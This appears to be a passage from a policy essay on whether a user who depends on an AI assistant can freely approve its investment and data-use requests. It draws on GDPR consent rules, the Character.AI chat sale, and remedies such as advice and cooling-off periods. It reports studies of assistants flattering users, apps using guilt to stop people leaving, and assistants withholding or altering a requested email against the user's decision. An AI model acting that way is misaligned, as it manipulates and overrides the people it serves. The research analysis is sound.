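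A separate set of scales measures problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages a person's life. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, some of the highest scorers on such a scale belonged to a group the researchers called "Fulfilled Dependent Users". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on similar "satisfied dependents", who were also less lonely. Dependence can come with benefits, and a high score doesn't show that a user would be better off without the chatbot.

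A user with a low score may still be unable to manage without the assistant. Ruth might report no distress at being separated from her assistant because it has never been unavailable, and she might not report a lost skill because she hasn't tried to use it. A general score also doesn't indicate whether she defers on a particular decision, since someone who would miss the assistant terribly might still read every fund document.

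### Flattery

An assistant might gain influence by telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who used the flattering assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

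In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Their judgment depended on whether the reply agreed with them. A warm, human-sounding reply affected their judgment no more than a neutral one, and it made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. So telling users that they are talking to an AI, as many American states will soon require, may do little to protect them from flattery. Making the assistant less friendly might not help much either.

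The 2025 preprint of the study suggests how flattery may work. The flattering assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. An assistant could praise Ruth for taking charge of her savings without mentioning the option of leaving them where they are.

More recent experiments found weaker effects. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a mildly flattering version, a strongly flattering version and one told to put accuracy first. Two hundred people discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and another 198 asked for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. The version they used had no detectable effect on how often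 they changed their opinions or on the quality of their finished emails.

One explanation is that the ordinary assistant was already quite flattering. In a standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly flattering one. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect on opinions. The two sets of results are compatible if flattery mainly strengthens what people want to believe about themselves. Ruth had no opinion about the fund for the assistant to agree with. If flattery influenced her approval, it was probably by making her trust the assistant more in general. None of these experiments tested whether this trust carries over to a financial decision.

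### Trying to leave

Attachment might also make it harder to end a conversation or refuse a request. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, chatting briefly before saying goodbye. In 37% of them, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt about leaving or a hint at something the user would miss.

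In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The messages also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The extra time was therefore poor evidence that they wanted to stay. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research, adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they sensed an intent to manipulate them.

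Ruth's assistant might respond to a refusal in the same way, by saying there is one more thing she should know about her savings. Repeated appeals can work even if each one is weak. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of changing her mind, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five will. The comparison is speculative, because the researchers studied companion apps and measured how long people stayed, not what they agreed to.

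Losing an assistant altogether can be painful even for someone who could easily find another to handle their bills. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been using. Some of them protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. GPT-5 could still help these users with the same tasks, so much of what they missed was the older model's manner.

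De Freitas and colleagues mention reactions resembling grief among users of the companion app Replika after the company removed its erotic role-play feature. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a Replika user who worries about what will become of the chatbot if the user can no longer talk to it. Other users felt guilty about deleting their chatbots or leaving them idle. Someone who feels this way might put up with terms they dislike rather than leave.

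But people who post about their distress are unlikely to be typical, and we can't estimate from their accounts how many users feel this way. The accounts also describe distress after a loss. A loss would affect a user's approval only if she expected it when deciding, as Ruth may have with the data request.

### Approving something other than what one asked for

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, comes closest to testing approvals within a relationship, though only a short and artificial one. Yang asked 360 people to imagine managing a $10,000 investment in a start-up. With an assistant's help, each wrote and sent a letter urging others to invest. In the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000 sixteen days later. All participants then chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

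For 60 of the participants, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. They could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five (75%) sent it as it was, seven sent a corrected letter and eight sent nothing. Participants did not think this assistant questioned their decision any more than an assistant that did what they asked.

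Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they now wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. The 34 may have changed their minds before sending the letter, but Yang asked only after it had gone, so some of them may have adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done. The 11 may not have noticed what they were sending.

The 11 may not have overlooked anything either, because people often changed their minds in this experiment. In another group, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as instructed, and 53 of 60 people sent it. Yet 26 of the 60 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, so at least 19 people sent the letter they had asked for and then said they wanted to suspend instead. The more solid finding is that three-quarters of people approved a letter that contradicted an instruction they had just given.

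Participants were less easily diverted when the assistant openly questioned or opposed their decision. Only 47% to 60% of them sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant simply complied, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Reminding participants of their earlier reasons for investing had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a shared history increased the assistant's influence. However, that history lasted only minutes, and no real money was at stake.

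The assistant in this experiment followed a script, but real models sometimes do something similar. In another of Yang's tests, a user talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses from six models, nine carried out the decision, 36 announced a pause or delay instead and 45 withheld the email.

Suppose Ruth regretted the transfer the next morning and told the assistant to move everything back into savings. The assistant might instead prepare an order to move half "for now", and she might well approve it. A provider that treated her approval as decisive would be relying on weaker evidence of what she wanted than her original instruction.

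It is unknown whether attachment would make such approvals more common. None of these studies measured both how attached or dependent people were and how many harmful requests they approved. The argument that affection influenced Ruth's clicks is plausible, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines findings about flattery, farewells and a scripted letter, which come from different people using different products.

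### Regret as a test

If we can't observe what influenced Ruth when she clicked, we might ask how she feels about it later. The people who said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent seem to have meant that the messages didn't express what they wanted. On this approach, an approval is suspect if the person later regrets it.

People also regret bad luck, so regret alone doesn't show whether they understood the risk they approved. Suppose a fund has a 20% chance of losing money in its first year. If 100 users approve it knowing this, about 20 will lose money. If another 100 approve it thinking it is as safe as a savings account, about 20 of them will lose money too. If the users who lose money regret their approval and the others don't, both groups will have about the same number of regretful users, although only the first group understood the risk. About 80 people in the second group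 will have no regrets, even though they never knew about the risk.

People may also feel no regret because the influence on them continues. Most of the users in *Who's in Charge?* who acted on false beliefs still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to regret what they had done. If Ruth's fund did badly and she asked the assistant whether she had made a mistake, it might reassure her that markets always recover, and her lack of regret would then come from the assistant, as her approval did.

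The timing of regret and the reason for it are more informative. Some users said they regretted their messages "instantly", which is hard to attribute to the outcome. Regret that begins only after a former partner replies with a rejection could be mostly about the rejection. It is also informative if a user objects to how she made the decision, for example by saying that she ignored her own doubts because the assistant seemed sure. But people can sincerely change their account of why they made a decision after it goes wrong.

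Some regret is normal even when nobody has interfered. In Yang's experiment, 43% of the people whose assistant just did what they asked ended up wanting something different. A study that used regret to detect undue pressure would therefore need a comparison group to measure how much more regret people felt when they had depended on an assistant.

The most useful time to ask Ruth would be the next morning, before the fund has risen or fallen much. Someone other than the assistant could go through the fund's documents with her and ask whether she would approve the transfer again. If she said no because she had never realised she could lose money, that would be good evidence that her approval was invalid. If she said yes, and complained only a year later when the fund had fallen by a third, she would probably be regretting the loss.

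## Whether consent to data use is free when refusal costs the user the assistant

If Ruth let the provider use her conversation history because she feared losing the assistant, asking her again the next morning would reveal little about whether she consented freely. She would still have that fear and would probably say yes again.

Consent to data use is a hard case partly because the request comes after the user has shared personal information. A shopper who joins a loyalty scheme, by contrast, decides before the shop has any record of her purchases. Ruth had already told the assistant about her bills and her health when the provider asked to use that information for offers. She could refuse the new use, but it was too late to choose whether to confide in the assistant.

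Leaving would also cost her everything the assistant remembers. Suppose she would need 20 hours to teach another assistant about her accounts, due dates and medicines. At £12 an hour, that comes to £240. Suppose also that she expects personalised offers to save her £10, but would pay £100 to keep her history out of marketing. If refusing were free, she would refuse. If she thinks refusing would cost her the assistant, she will agree, because losing £90 is better than losing £240. In general, she says yes when

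H − B < S

where H is what the new use of her data costs her, B is what she gains from it, and S is what she expects to lose by refusing. When S is zero, a yes shows that she thinks she will gain. When S is £240, it shows only that she thinks she will lose less than £240.

S grows as she uses the assistant, even if the provider does nothing to raise it. But the provider that wants her consent also decides whether people who refuse can keep using the assistant, so it controls much of S.

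### What European law requires

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has several tests that in effect limit S. Britain kept these tests in its own version of the law after leaving the EU, so they would apply to Ruth.

A company does not need consent for every use of data. The assistant can't pay a gas bill without the account number, so the provider may use the number to carry out its contract with Ruth. The contract doesn't justify using her data for personalised offers, because the assistant can pay bills without them. Article 9 gives health information extra protection, and a company will normally need the person's explicit consent to use it for marketing.

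Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove it has consent. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, a clear imbalance between the person and the company counts against consent being free, as does being unable to refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Consent is also suspect if the company requires it for a service that does not need the data. Article 7 requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of whether the company has done this.

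The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national privacy regulators, illustrated these tests in guidelines it adopted in 2020. In one example, a photo-editing app won't work unless users let it track their location for advertising. Editing photos requires neither tracking nor advertising, so their consent is not free. In another, a woman stops letting a lifestyle app record her phone's movements, and the app then works only to a limited extent. The Board counts that as a detriment. In a third, a man stops sharing his tastes with a fashion shop and goes back to receiving its general discounts. The Board finds no detriment there, because he has lost only an incentive that the shop was allowed to offer.

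A company also can't defend a bundled request by pointing out that people could use a competitor. The Board rejects this argument because the freedom to refuse would then depend on what other companies did.

For consent to be specific, the company must state each purpose and ask about it separately. For consent to be informed, people need to know at least which company wants their data, what data it wants and why, and that they can withdraw consent.

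### Paying to refuse

A company might let users refuse but charge them for it. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to refuse data uses a service does not need without giving up the service altogether. The company should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Later that year, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram and paying for a subscription, which initially started at €9.99 a month.

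In an April 2024 opinion on large online platforms, the Board concluded that a choice between consenting and paying will not produce valid consent in most cases. It said platforms should consider also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as advertisements matched to the page rather than the person. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its model under a separate law on digital markets. British guidance from the same year is more permissive and allows the model if the company can show that people choose freely, taking into account the fee, any imbalance of power and whether both versions offer the same core service.

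The Board's opinion matters for Ruth because it lists how much a person relies on a service as a factor that can create an imbalance. A dependent user's consent might therefore be invalid even if a casual user's consent to the same request is valid. But the opinion covers only large platforms, so a small assistant provider could argue that it does not apply.

The size of the fee matters too. If personalised offers earn the provider £3 a month more per user than ordinary ones, charging people £3 a month to refuse leaves it no worse off. If it charges £15, the other £12 doesn't replace lost income, and the provider can charge it only because users don't want to lose the assistant. Even £3 may be too much for someone on a small pension, who would then have less privacy than a richer user.

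The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of consent, when developing AI. If a user refused a website's request to use cookies, the website would also have to wait six months before making the same request again. The proposal would not change the definition of consent or the conditions for consent in Article 7.

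### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company that holds people's conversations may sell those conversations along with the business. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced an auction of substantially all its assets, which included users' chats.

Character.AI's chatbot told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without their explicit permission, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). But the privacy policy, which the company had updated on 1 July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. When consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised that whatever a user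 shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Someone who believed these answers agreed to much less than the policy allowed.

In November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. The signed contract, which Rijo (2026) analysed in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and privacy would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules after that.

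The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats on 23 November. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the chats again. Each chat was linked to a user's profile and internet address, and sometimes to a risk score. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

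The coalition asked the court to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and impose conditions to protect users. Its filing also argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information at all (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

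Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories. No under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

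The promise about minors is an important concession, but it may not cover everyone the states were worried about. They had objected to the sale of chats that users "created when they were minors". A 19-year-old woman who confided in a chatbot at 16 no longer has an under-18 account, so her old chats could still be transferred. The promise also depends on the company knowing who is under 18.

The company has a point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose their characters. But that also gives the users most attached to the service the strongest reason to accept whatever the new owner does with their chats. A policy analyst quoted by Smalley thinks customers should at least have to opt in before their data moves. That would be an improvement, but users would still not be free to refuse if refusing meant losing years of conversations. They would also need a way to take a copy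 with them.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates users' relationships with AI companions as well as their data. The rules, which five government bodies jointly issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They ban providers from inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships. They also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, according to Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). This second ban could cover a companion that persuades a user to approve a bad investment or give up her data.

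*中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026) describes Chinese rules that forbid providers to make dependence or psychological control a goal of the service. If providers find that a user has become overly dependent, they must remind her with a pop-up or similar notice that she is talking to an AI. The reminder seems unlikely to help Ruth, who has never thought the assistant was a person.

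In the Legal Daily essay *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), Cui Jingzi argues that dependence matters for consent because, as it grows, it gradually weakens a user's prudence and may seriously erode her ability to form a will of her own. Cui would therefore require systems to stop as soon as a user asks, without using emotional pressure to keep her from leaving.

The rules work alongside China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Under its Article 16, a company may not refuse to serve someone because she withholds or withdraws consent, unless the service needs the data. This is stricter than the GDPR, which doesn't ban making service conditional on consent outright but gives it great weight in deciding whether consent is free. In Legal Daily's interview *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li says that buying or using a companion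 robot does not amount to blanket, permanent and irrevocable consent. A company that wants to train models on a user's data should tell her so prominently and get her separate consent, because a general clause isn't enough.

However, the 2026 rules might not protect Ruth. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. An assistant that only paid her bills would not be covered. Her evening chats with the assistant might bring it under the rules, but a provider could argue that the chats are incidental to the service.

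### Advertising and the case for trading data

Browning (2026) argues in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that companies offering AI companions have a financial reason to keep people talking. Probing questions lengthen chats, which supply data that makes the companion more engaging. The companies may then share what they learn with advertisers, often without telling users clearly. In May 2025, for example, Italy's privacy regulator fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million. It found that the company lacked an appropriate legal basis for processing users' data and had not properly told them what it collected or why.

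In a joint report, a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po and the European consumer organisation BEUC doubt that consent is an adequate basis for using such intimate conversations, especially when the user is vulnerable. They recommend that a planned EU law on digital fairness ban exploitative personalisation and features designed to be addictive. These bans would apply whatever users had agreed to.

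A ban on exploitative personalisation would go further than Figueroa's proposed ban on undisclosed promotion. Under Figueroa's ban, Ruth's provider could still choose offers based on what she said about her chest pain, as long as it labelled each one as an advertisement. She would know that the travel insurance was an advertisement but not why she was seeing it. But a ban on exploitative personalisation would have to define "exploitative", and regulators and companies would argue about the definition.

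There is a good case for letting people trade their data. Browning accepts that companions need a lot of data to work well. An assistant that forgot everything overnight would be useless to Ruth, and an offer of a cheaper energy tariff might be worth more to her because it took account of her bills. Income from offers can also keep the price of an assistant down. Some people would rather give data than money, and forbidding this would take away an option that matters most to people with little to spend. If everyone could refuse and still keep the assistant, those who agreed would be subsidising those who didn't.

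Much of this is convincing, but it groups together two different uses of data. Remembering Ruth's gas account helps the assistant do what she asked. The assistant could do that work without the provider using her health questions to sell insurance. The argument that personalisation needs data therefore justifies only the memory, and the marketing has to be defended as a fair trade.

A trade is fair only if people can turn it down. The winning bid for Character.AI gives a rough idea of what users' histories are worth to a company. It comes to about $1.50 for each American account, and that also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. Bankruptcy and lawsuits lowered that price, and an active provider might earn much more from its users' data. But someone with two years of conversations could easily lose more by leaving than the provider gains from her consent. If so, the provider could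 let her refuse and keep the assistant without giving up much, and her consent would be better evidence that she wanted the trade.

### Testing Ruth's second approval

Ruth deliberately clicked "allow", so her approval was unambiguous, but the provider needed explicit consent to use her questions about chest pain. The request to use her "conversation history" did not mention health, and she may not have been thinking about her health questions when she clicked. The provider could not safely treat that click as permission to use them for marketing.

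The request was not specific either, because "personalise offers" covers everything from energy tariffs to investments. The provider should have let her agree to one kind of offer without the others.

Whether she was informed depends on what else the screen showed. If the only explanation was that the provider wanted to use her history to personalise offers, she did not know whose offers they were or that she could change her mind, and a new user could make the same complaint.

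There was probably a clear imbalance between the provider and the user. The provider is not her employer or a public authority, but her household depends on its product. People also rely on their banks and phone companies, which routinely ask for marketing consent, but customers can usually refuse a bank's marketing and keep their accounts.

If the provider would have stopped paying Ruth's bills had she refused, it bundled the service with consent that the service did not need, and her approval was almost certainly not free. The case is harder if she could have refused without losing anything but didn't know it. The ban on bundling concerns what the provider would have done, so the provider did not break it. But the GDPR also requires a genuine choice, and Ruth did not think she had one. The better view is that the provider should bear the consequences of her mistake, because it has to prove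 that she consented and could have corrected her with one sentence on the screen.

The last test is whether she could withdraw consent without detriment. Stopping the marketing would have to be as easy as the click, and the assistant would have to keep working as before. If it became slower or forgot her accounts, she would be like the woman with the lifestyle app. If she only stopped receiving personalised discounts, she would be like the fashion shop's customer.

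A regulator could therefore reject this approval solely because the purpose is vague and health isn't mentioned, without deciding how dependent Ruth is.

### If she could refuse and keep the assistant

Now suppose the only difference is that Ruth can refuse and keep the assistant with everything it remembers, and the screen tells her so. S falls to zero. If she values her privacy at £100 and the offers at £10, she now refuses. If she agrees, that is good evidence that she expects to gain.

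The consent is no longer bundled with her bill payments, and she can refuse without detriment. She still relies on the provider, but it can no longer use that reliance to get her data, so the imbalance matters much less. She might still agree to avoid disappointing the assistant, but not out of fear that her bills would go unpaid.

The request would still be vague, though, and would not mention her health, so Ruth would be free to refuse something she did not understand. The provider would have to ask a more specific question, such as whether it may use what she has said about her energy bills to suggest tariffs for the next year. If the screen also named the companies involved and showed her how to stop, her yes would probably be valid even though she depends on the assistant. This is a strong reason to give dependent users a real choice rather than treat all their approvals as invalid.

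Ruth's freedom would also depend on the provider keeping its promise. It might change its terms, or go bankrupt and sell the assistant to a company that made no such promise. She would be better protected if she could leave and take her history with her.

Article 20 of the GDPR gives her a right to do this, called data portability. She can ask for the personal data she has provided in a computer-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where technically possible. The right applies when a company processes data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, which covers most of what an assistant does. Under official guidance, "provided" data includes records of what she did, such as the payments she approved, but not what the company has inferred about her. Ruth could take her messages and her list of bills, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that she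 worries about money in winter.

If a portable file cut the time she needed to set up another assistant from 20 hours to two, S would fall from £240 to £24. She would then have refused in the original case, where refusing meant leaving, because the trade would have cost her £90. This saving depends on another assistant being able to use the file, which few people would test before they needed to. The file also would not reproduce the manner of an assistant she was fond of.

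Portability therefore can't replace the right to refuse and stay. The Board's rule about competitors supports this, because telling unwilling users to take their data elsewhere would still make them leave in order to refuse. But portability would help a user if the provider broke its promise or sold the business. The provider she moved to might ask for the same permission on her first evening, but she would have built up little there that she could lose by refusing.

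## Whether independent advice, delay and withdrawal can restore free approval

A clearer screen doesn't help a user who understands a request but can't bring herself to refuse it. Ruth might know that the fund could lose a third of its value, and prefer to keep her savings safe, yet click "allow" because she no longer goes against the assistant's advice. Courts and medical researchers have long dealt with people in similar positions by bringing in someone from outside the relationship, allowing time for second thoughts, or letting the person withdraw.

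### What an independent adviser does

In *Etridge*, the House of Lords set out what a solicitor should do for a wife who is about to guarantee her husband's debts. The solicitor first explains that they are involved because the bank will use their advice to dispute any later claim that her husband overbore her. An adviser could take Ruth through much the same steps.

| Step | For the wife | For Ruth |
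|---|---|---|
| Meet privately | Her husband is not in the room | The assistant takes no part in the conversation |
| Explain the documents | What she is signing, and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt | What the fund's own documents say about charges, lock-ins and commission |
| Explain the risks | How much she could owe, and what else could repay the debt | How much she could lose, and what she would live on if she did |
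| State the choice | The decision is hers alone | She can leave her savings alone and the assistant will still pay her bills |
| Confirm her wish | Whether to go ahead or have the solicitor negotiate | Whether to go ahead, refuse or invest less |

The adviser needs facts that only the stronger party has. A bank must send the solicitor details of the husband's debts and the proposed loan, and a solicitor who can't get the necessary information should not confirm that they have advised the wife. Ruth's provider would similarly have to disclose which funds the assistant compared and what the provider earns from each. A bank that suspects a wife is not acting freely must also tell her solicitor why. For Ruth's provider, the equivalent might be sharing its log of her approvals.

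Most of these steps improve understanding. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone else's influence, so advice doesn't always free her from it. The private meeting and the statement that she has a choice do the most to reduce that influence.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research, also changes who asks for consent. Because a patient may find it hard to refuse a study run by the doctor who treats her, someone qualified and independent of that relationship must seek her consent, according to Clinical Leader (2024). Under a similar rule, the assistant could find a fund and prepare the paperwork, but Ruth's bank would ask her whether to go ahead. She could then refuse without feeling that she was letting the assistant down. If she was afraid of losing the assistant, having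 the bank ask would help only if the provider had promised to keep the service running.

### Whether advice changes decisions

There is little evidence that independent advice changes what people decide. The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* called the system a charade. One wife, Mrs Wallace, said she had spent three or four minutes at most with a solicitor, who was in fact working for the bank. Lord Nicholls found the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, so he spelled out the steps. But if a wife's own solicitor advises her badly, the bank can usually still enforce the guarantee, and she has to sue the solicitor. A provider could likewise use an adviser's signature to protect itself without making Ruth's approval any freer.

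Even good advice from a person may not persuade someone who trusts an AI more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Klingbeil and colleagues suggesting that people may follow an AI's advice over an expert's, even against clear evidence and against their own interests. It seems that no one has tested how long-term users of an assistant act after seeing a human adviser. A useful trial would count how often the advice led them to reject bad offers and how often it led them to reject good ones.

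### A professional or a friend

If a bad choice of fund typically costs Ruth £3,000, paying an adviser £150 to catch every mistake would be worthwhile only if the assistant chose badly more than one time in 20. For the fund that costs her £5,600 over ten years, the fee would be worthwhile if there were more than about a 3% chance that a commission had steered her into it.

The Lords let the same solicitor act for husband and wife if there is no conflict of interest, because this saves money and some wives prefer a solicitor they know. This would be a poor model for assistants, because an adviser who relied on a provider for business would have a reason not to upset that provider. The provider could instead pay a fixed fee to an adviser of Ruth's choice, whether or not she gave her approval.

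Asking a friend or relative would cost nothing, and they might notice that a risky fund was out of character for Ruth. But she would have to tell them about her savings, and those closest to her may have interests of their own. Lord Nicholls's examples of undue influence include a nephew's influence over an elderly aunt and a secretary-companion's over an elderly employer. A friend may also know less about funds than the assistant does, and so be better able to judge whether the decision is really Ruth's than whether the fund is a good investment.

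### A second AI

An AI from another provider could read the fund's documents in seconds, and it should be a better check than the same assistant asked again. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that all six models it tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, not just a different one.

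Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to judge which of two responses was better. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Across all the leading models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across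 Models* (2026) also found that using a different family of models barely reduced shared error.

If the same correlation applied to fund documents, we could estimate how often two AIs would both miss a serious charge:

chance that both miss it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that each one misses it and r is the correlation between their errors. If each misses one charge in 20 and r is 0.42, both will miss it in about one fund in 45. That is much closer to the one in 25 for asking the same assistant again than to the one in 400 for a friend who checks independently. The second AI would catch just over half of the first one's oversights, which is useful but much less than an independent reader would catch.

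How strongly different models' errors correlate on fund documents is unknown, and the correlation varies between tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six companies' models on 41 questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by at least four of the six.

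Choosing a fund also involves predicting the future. Spiro (2026) found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that three older models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because some correlation is unavoidable. For example, two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance are wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

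People may also read too much into agreement between AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, before and after seeing AI advice. In two of the three tasks, people were slightly more accurate with three AI advisers than with one. Five advisers gave no further benefit. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one of the three agreed. If a second AI agreed with Ruth's assistant, it might therefore raise her confidence much more than it should, and its objections would be more useful to her than its agreement.

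A second AI can fill some gaps in Ruth's knowledge, but it can't make her feel free to refuse. She could also become dependent on it, its provider might start selling funds too, and she would be giving another company details of her savings. She would do better to use it only for rare, large decisions. It should get the documents directly from the fund company, so that the assistant can't choose which ones it reads, and give reasons against buying without knowing what the assistant recommended.

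### Explaining the decision back

Researchers who follow the Declaration of Helsinki must check that participants understand a study, for example through discussion. Ruth's bank could likewise ask her to explain in her own words what she is buying, how much she could lose and what happens if she does nothing. If she describes the fund as a savings account with a better rate, the bank will learn that she has misunderstood it, which it could not tell from a click.

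It seems to matter whether the assistant or the user does the explaining. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites findings that a model's explanations can make people rely on it more, while questions that prompt people to reason about its answers can help them spot flawed claims. Those studies concern answers from language models, not permission requests. No one has tested whether explaining a decision back helps people who have depended on an assistant for years.

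But Ruth could repeat an incomplete summary perfectly, and the assistant might coach her. Even if she explains the fund well, she may feel unable to refuse it. The bank could partly test for that by asking what she thinks would happen if she said no.

### Time to change her mind

Many laws let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, but few customers do. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that must offer this right and received 155 responses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers in person. Over four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing.

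Sovern told Marketplace in *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that low use of cooling-off rights may mean that they do no good, or that they lead sellers to offer deals people don't want to cancel.

An Australian experiment suggests that inertia is part of the reason. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an online survey of 759 people. None of those who had to get in touch to change their minds did so. When the researchers contacted people and asked them to choose again, 30% switched, according to Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016). Paul Harrison, who led the study, said in The New Daily's *'Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us'* (2016) that sellers use the right to cancel as a sales tactic, because people seldom change their minds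 once they have signed. An assistant could use the same tactic by telling Ruth that she can always cancel later.

These results are a reason not to treat Ruth's silence during a cooling-off period as a second approval. It would be better to delay the transfer, have someone contact her after a week, and leave the money where it is if she doesn't answer. If the fund would earn three percentage points more a year than her savings account, the week's delay would cost her about £17 on average. Delaying the purchase also avoids the moral hazard that Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* lists among the drawbacks of cooling-off. If Ruth could cancel a completed purchase for a full refund, she could wait to see whether the fund fell, then cancel and leave the company with the loss.

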